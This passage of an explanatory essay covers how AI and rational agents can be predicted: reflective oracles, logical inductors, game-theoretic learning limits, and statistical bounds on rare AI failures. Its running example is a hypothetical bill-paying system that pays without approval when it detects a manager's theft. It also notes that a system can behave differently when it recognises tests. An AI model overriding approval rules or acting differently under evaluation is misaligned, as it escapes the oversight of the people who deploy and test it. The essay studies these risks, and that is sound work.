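A contrary program can ask the oracle whether the program's own probability of outputting 1 is greater than 0.5, then output 0 if the oracle answers yes and 1 if it answers no. If that probability were greater than 0.5, the oracle would always answer yes and the program would always output 0, which is a contradiction. If it were less than 0.5, the oracle would always answer no and the program would always output 1, which is also a contradiction. The probability must therefore be exactly 0.5, with the oracle answering yes half the time. If the program asked about 0.3 instead, the oracle would have to answer yes 70 per cent of the time, and the program would output 1 with a probability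 of 0.3.

Fallenstein and her co-authors used a fixed-point theorem that allows for jumps to prove that suitable odds exist for all programs and all questions at once. No ordinary program can do what the oracle does. If one could, a contrary program could calculate how likely the oracle was to answer yes about it, then make the likelier answer wrong. They also showed that agents who use the oracle to choose their best actions play a Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies in which nobody can do better by changing only their own. In games such as rock-paper-scissors, players reach an equilibrium only by acting at random.

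However, the oracle doesn't help the buyer with Ruth. It works because a program at its threshold receives an unpredictable yes or no, and never a fixed probability that it could act against. Ruth hears the buyer's probability before she acts. If he says "50 per cent", she refuses, and his prediction is wrong.

### When a correct probability is no use

A prediction of 50 per cent for the contrary program is exactly right, but someone who knew nothing about the program might have made the same prediction. Under the oracle's penalty rule, a forecaster who always says 50 per cent receives a penalty of 0.25 every time. The average penalty is 0.21 for a correct forecast of 70 per cent and less than 0.05 for a correct forecast of 95 per cent.

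Suppose the bill-paying system will pay without approval in 2 out of 100 cases. One predictor gives a 2 per cent chance in every case. Another gives 100 per cent in those two cases and 0 in the other 98. Both predictors' probabilities match how often the events happen, but only the second predictor identifies which payments the company needs to stop. Zhou and colleagues explain that some uncertainty comes from a lack of information or computing power, which a better predictor could reduce, while some is real randomness that nobody can remove. Uncertainty about a decision the system reaches by reasoning may be of the first kind, but if the system tosses a coin, the best forecast anyone can give is 50 per cent.

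Zhou and colleagues also separate how well a system works from how well one can predict its failures. In their example, a program sends complaints to one of five departments. If it always picked a wrong department, it would be useless for sorting complaints, but anybody could predict with certainty that it would fail. People may prefer a system that fails less often, even if its failures are harder to predict.

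Whether a probability is useful also depends on the decision. If there is a 50 per cent chance that Ruth will sell, the buyer still doesn't know whether to order a new sign for the shop. But a developer can decide to leave an AI system switched off if there is a 50 per cent chance that it will seriously harm someone. Developers have trouble mainly when the probability is small and they need to know whether it is one in a thousand or one in a billion.

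### Probabilities for unfinished calculations

Ordinary probability theory assumes that people have already worked out everything that follows from what they know. Ruth hasn't done so on Monday, and neither has an AI system halfway through its reasoning. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and four co-authors described "logical inductors", which assign probabilities to mathematical statements, including statements about what a program will output, before anyone has proved or refuted them. A logical inductor revises its probabilities every day as it calculates.

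The idea is easiest to understand as a market in which each statement has a ticket that pays 1 dollar if the statement is true. The inductor's probability for a statement is the price of its ticket. The traders are programs that can quickly work out what to buy and sell, and the inductor sets prices so that no trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. Suppose a slow program, given any whole number, provably always outputs an even number. A trader that detected the pattern could keep buying tickets for "the next output is even" until the price was close to 1 dollar. The inductor therefore learns to assign a high probability to an even output long before it could finish running the program. This shortcut gives a probability for a general feature of the output, not the exact output.

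A logical inductor can also assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities. One such statement is "On day *n*, the inductor gives this statement a probability below 50 per cent". At a price of 30 cents the statement is true and traders should buy, while at 70 cents it is false and they should sell. Garrabrant and his co-authors proved that the price approaches 50 cents as *n* increases. They require traders to change their bets gradually as the price changes, so no trader can switch abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents. As with the reflective oracle, blurring the threshold makes a consistent answer possible. When no such paradox arises, the inductor gradually learns what its own probabilities are.

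This is good evidence that a system can coherently use probabilities to predict itself. It is much less helpful to an engineer, because the theorems are about the long run and don't establish when the probabilities will become accurate, and the known procedure is far too slow to use.

An agent can even choose badly because it is certain about its own actions. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, describe an agent that can take either a 5-dollar or a 10-dollar bill and cares only about money. If it values each option by averaging over the cases in which it takes that option, and is already certain that it will take the 5 dollars, it has no cases of taking the 10 to average over and must divide zero by zero. A similar agent that searches for proofs can prove "if I take the 10 dollars, I will get nothing", and take the 5 dollars because of that proof. The statement is true in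 logic because the agent doesn't take the 10 dollars, and a false condition implies anything. The averaging agent could avoid dividing by zero by keeping at least a 1 per cent chance of taking each option, which would cost it only 5 cents per choice on average in this example.

### Learning to predict a rational opponent

A predictor often has to learn how an agent behaves by watching it, while the agent watches the predictor. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that two players in a repeated game will learn to predict each other if each begins by giving a positive probability, however small, to the strategy the other actually uses. Game theorists call this condition a "grain of truth".

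In 1997 John Nachbar showed why this condition is hard to meet. Suppose two players repeatedly choose heads or tails. One wins a dollar if the coins match, and the other wins a dollar if they don't. Each considers every strategy the opponent could calculate in 1,000 steps, then works out the best reply. That reply may have to anticipate all of those strategies, which can take more than 1,000 steps. In that case, the strategies the players actually use are outside the range they considered. Nachbar's theorem doesn't depend on counting steps, and it applies to many repeated games. If players consider a sufficiently varied and similar range of strategies for themselves and their opponents, they can't learn to predict the game while also playing best replies to their beliefs.

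Dean Foster and Peyton Young proved a different limit in 2001. They also used games like the one with the coins, but in theirs each payoff changes slightly at random before the first round and then stays fixed. Each player knows only their own payoffs and always does what is best given their forecasts, taking future rounds into account. In some of these games, the players can't learn to predict each other even approximately, whatever learning rule they use. For a positive fraction of the time, a forecast differs substantially from the true probability.

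The proof depends on the same kind of jump as Ruth's firm rule. With the original payoffs, both players could show heads half the time and neither could gain by doing anything else. Suppose the player who wants the coins to match now gets 1.02 dollars for two heads, but still gets 1 dollar for two tails and loses 1 dollar otherwise. Looking only at the next round, he is indifferent between heads and tails only if he thinks the other player has a 49.75 per cent chance of showing heads. At 49.8 per cent he always shows heads, and at 49.7 he always shows tails. His estimate is almost never exactly at the threshold, so he almost never acts at random. But if he acts predictably, an opponent who has learned to predict him wins every time, and once he foresaw this, he could do better by choosing differently.

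Grofman (1974) claims in *Rational choice models and self-fulfilling and self-defeating prophecies* that people who maximise expected utility remain predictable in terms of probabilities even when prophecies affect them. Foster and Young's result counts against this claim because it shows that such people can't always learn to predict one another, though an observer who takes no part may still be able to predict them.

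Their result covers only players who are perfectly rational and whose interests conflict. In 2003 Foster and Young showed that players who are nearly rational, and so sometimes choose a slightly worse option, can learn to play close to an equilibrium most of the time. For such a player, the chance of showing heads rises gradually as the forecast passes 49.75 per cent, instead of jumping from 0 to 1. A developer who tests an AI system may not be in such a game, because the system may have nothing to gain by being unpredictable.

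### Agents that can model one another

Marcus Hutter's AIXI, the best-known theoretical model of a very intelligent agent, can't model another AIXI. It considers every environment that a computer program could simulate and picks the actions with the best expected results. But AIXI itself is uncomputable, so the environments it considers don't include one containing a second AIXI. Demski and Garrabrant point out a related problem for an agent that is part of its world. The agent is smaller than the world, so it can't store a complete and accurate model of it.

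In 2016 Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benja Fallenstein used reflective oracles to solve the grain-of-truth problem. They started with the class of all programs that can consult a reflective oracle. An agent that assigns probabilities to everything in this class and chooses the best action is itself such a program, so two of these agents give each other's strategies a positive probability from the start. Working out a best reply no longer takes an agent outside the range of strategies it considers, so Nachbar's difficulty doesn't arise. Where two actions are equally good, the oracle can supply the random choice that Foster and Young's players almost never make.

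Learning to predict is even harder if the agents don't know the rules of the game, because an agent that never tries an action may never discover that its beliefs about that action are wrong. Leike and his co-authors therefore used agents that occasionally pick one of their hypotheses at random, in proportion to its probability, and act for a while as if it were true. They proved that these agents come arbitrarily close to playing an equilibrium.

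In 2025, Cole Wyeth, Hutter, Leike and Taylor gave a more general solution, in a class of strategies that includes every computable one, and showed that ordinary computation can approximate it as closely as one likes. They also applied the solution to agents that predict their own actions instead of planning them. The same year, Alexander Meulemans and colleagues studied agents that predict both their observations and their own actions. Such an agent is uncertain about itself in the same way it is uncertain about the rest of the world. If it thinks that another agent runs a similar algorithm, its own likely action is evidence about what the other will do, which can lead the two to cooperate where ordinary rational players wouldn't.

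These agents are more intelligent than anything people could build, yet they can consistently predict themselves and one another. If a probability counts as a prediction, they are counterexamples to the idea that intelligence itself makes agents unpredictable. However, each one predicts agents whose enormous resources match its own, so this doesn't show that a simpler predictor could predict them. The proofs also guarantee only that the forecasts eventually become accurate.

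### How small an error anyone can prove

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum require any probabilistic forecast to have a provable error margin, but they see no reliable way to get one for the kinds of systems likely to be generally intelligent.

Statisticians can prove an error margin for any system whose behaviour they can sample, however intelligent it is, without understanding how it reasons. Suppose a developer puts the bill-paying system through 10,000 trials and it never pays without approval. If its true failure rate were 0.03 per cent, the chance of 10,000 clean trials would be 0.9997 to the power of 10,000, or about 5 per cent. If the rate were higher, a clean record would be even less likely. The developer can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is at most about 0.03 per cent.

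That limit still allows 300 failures in a million uses. The developer would need about 3 million clean trials to lower it to one in a million, and about 3 billion to lower it to one in a billion. 300 failures may be tolerable if the worst result is an unapproved payment, but if a single failure could kill a great many people, even a million clean trials wouldn't be nearly enough. Copies of the same system may also fail together, so all 300 failures could come on one day, when the copies meet the same unusual situation.

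The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble actual use. Suppose the system pays without approval in 40 per cent of the cases in which it discovers that the manager is stealing, and never otherwise. If it discovers a theft in one payment out of 100,000, it has a 96 per cent chance of getting through 10,000 trials without a failure. The developer's limit of 300 failures in a million is then correct, since the true figure is about 4. But if companies start buying the system because they suspect fraud, it may discover a theft in one payment out of 100. The same system will then make about 4,000 unapproved payments in a million. Trials can also fail to resemble use when thefts are no more common than before, because a system that recognises tests can behave differently in them.

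Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are wrong if they mean that nobody can prove an error margin for a generally intelligent system. Their claim is much easier to defend if they mean that nobody can prove the margin will still hold when the system does something new. That proof would have to show that the system's use resembles its trials. Deliberation makes this harder to show, because a conclusion the system hasn't reached yet may change how it behaves in situations that look just like the trials.

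Researchers have also looked for ways to estimate rare failures without billions of trials. In 2024 Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton tested methods for estimating how often small language models, with one to four layers, would produce a particular word when given random inputs. They chose words that came up between once in 100,000 and once in a billion inputs, and allowed each method to run the model about 65,000 times. In that many runs on random inputs, the word would usually never appear.

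The most accurate method was importance sampling, which picks inputs likely to produce the word and then corrects for that selection. Suppose only one input in 10,000 is of a dangerous kind, and the model fails on 5 out of 1,000 inputs of this kind. If it never fails on the others, its overall failure rate is 0.005 ÷ 10,000, or one in 2 million, and estimating this took only 1,000 runs. A method that extrapolates from the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs was less accurate but still beat plain sampling. Importance sampling requires some idea of which inputs are dangerous. A program can search for them when the target is a single word and the model is small, but for the bill-paying system, somebody would have to think of the case of a dishonest manager.

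Erik Jones and colleagues at Anthropic, an AI company, published a method for larger models in 2025. They estimated how likely a model is to respond harmfully to each of a modest number of test requests, even if it doesn't do so when tested. They then looked at the highest probabilities and found that the maximum rises in a regular way as the number of requests increases.

To see how the forecast works, suppose the worst of 100 requests has one chance in 100 million (10^−8) of getting a harmful response, and the worst of 1,000 has one chance in 10,000 (10^−4). Multiplying the number of requests by ten has halved the exponent. If the pattern continues, the worst of 10,000 requests will have one chance in 100, and the worst of 100,000 will have one in 10. A developer who had tested only 1,000 requests, and had probably never seen a harmful response, could predict this much higher risk at 100,000.

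Jones and colleagues report that such forecasts could predict several kinds of bad behaviour, including help with dangerous chemistry and attempts to gain power, for up to 1,000 times as many requests as they had tested. This is much better than counting failures because it gives a warning before the first one. But the forecast is an extrapolation with no guaranteed margin of error, and it assumes that later requests come from the same source as the tested ones. A user who searches for the model's weaknesses isn't drawing requests at random. And if every tested invoice comes from an honest manager, the probabilities may all be close to zero and not show what the system will do when it discovers a manager stealing.
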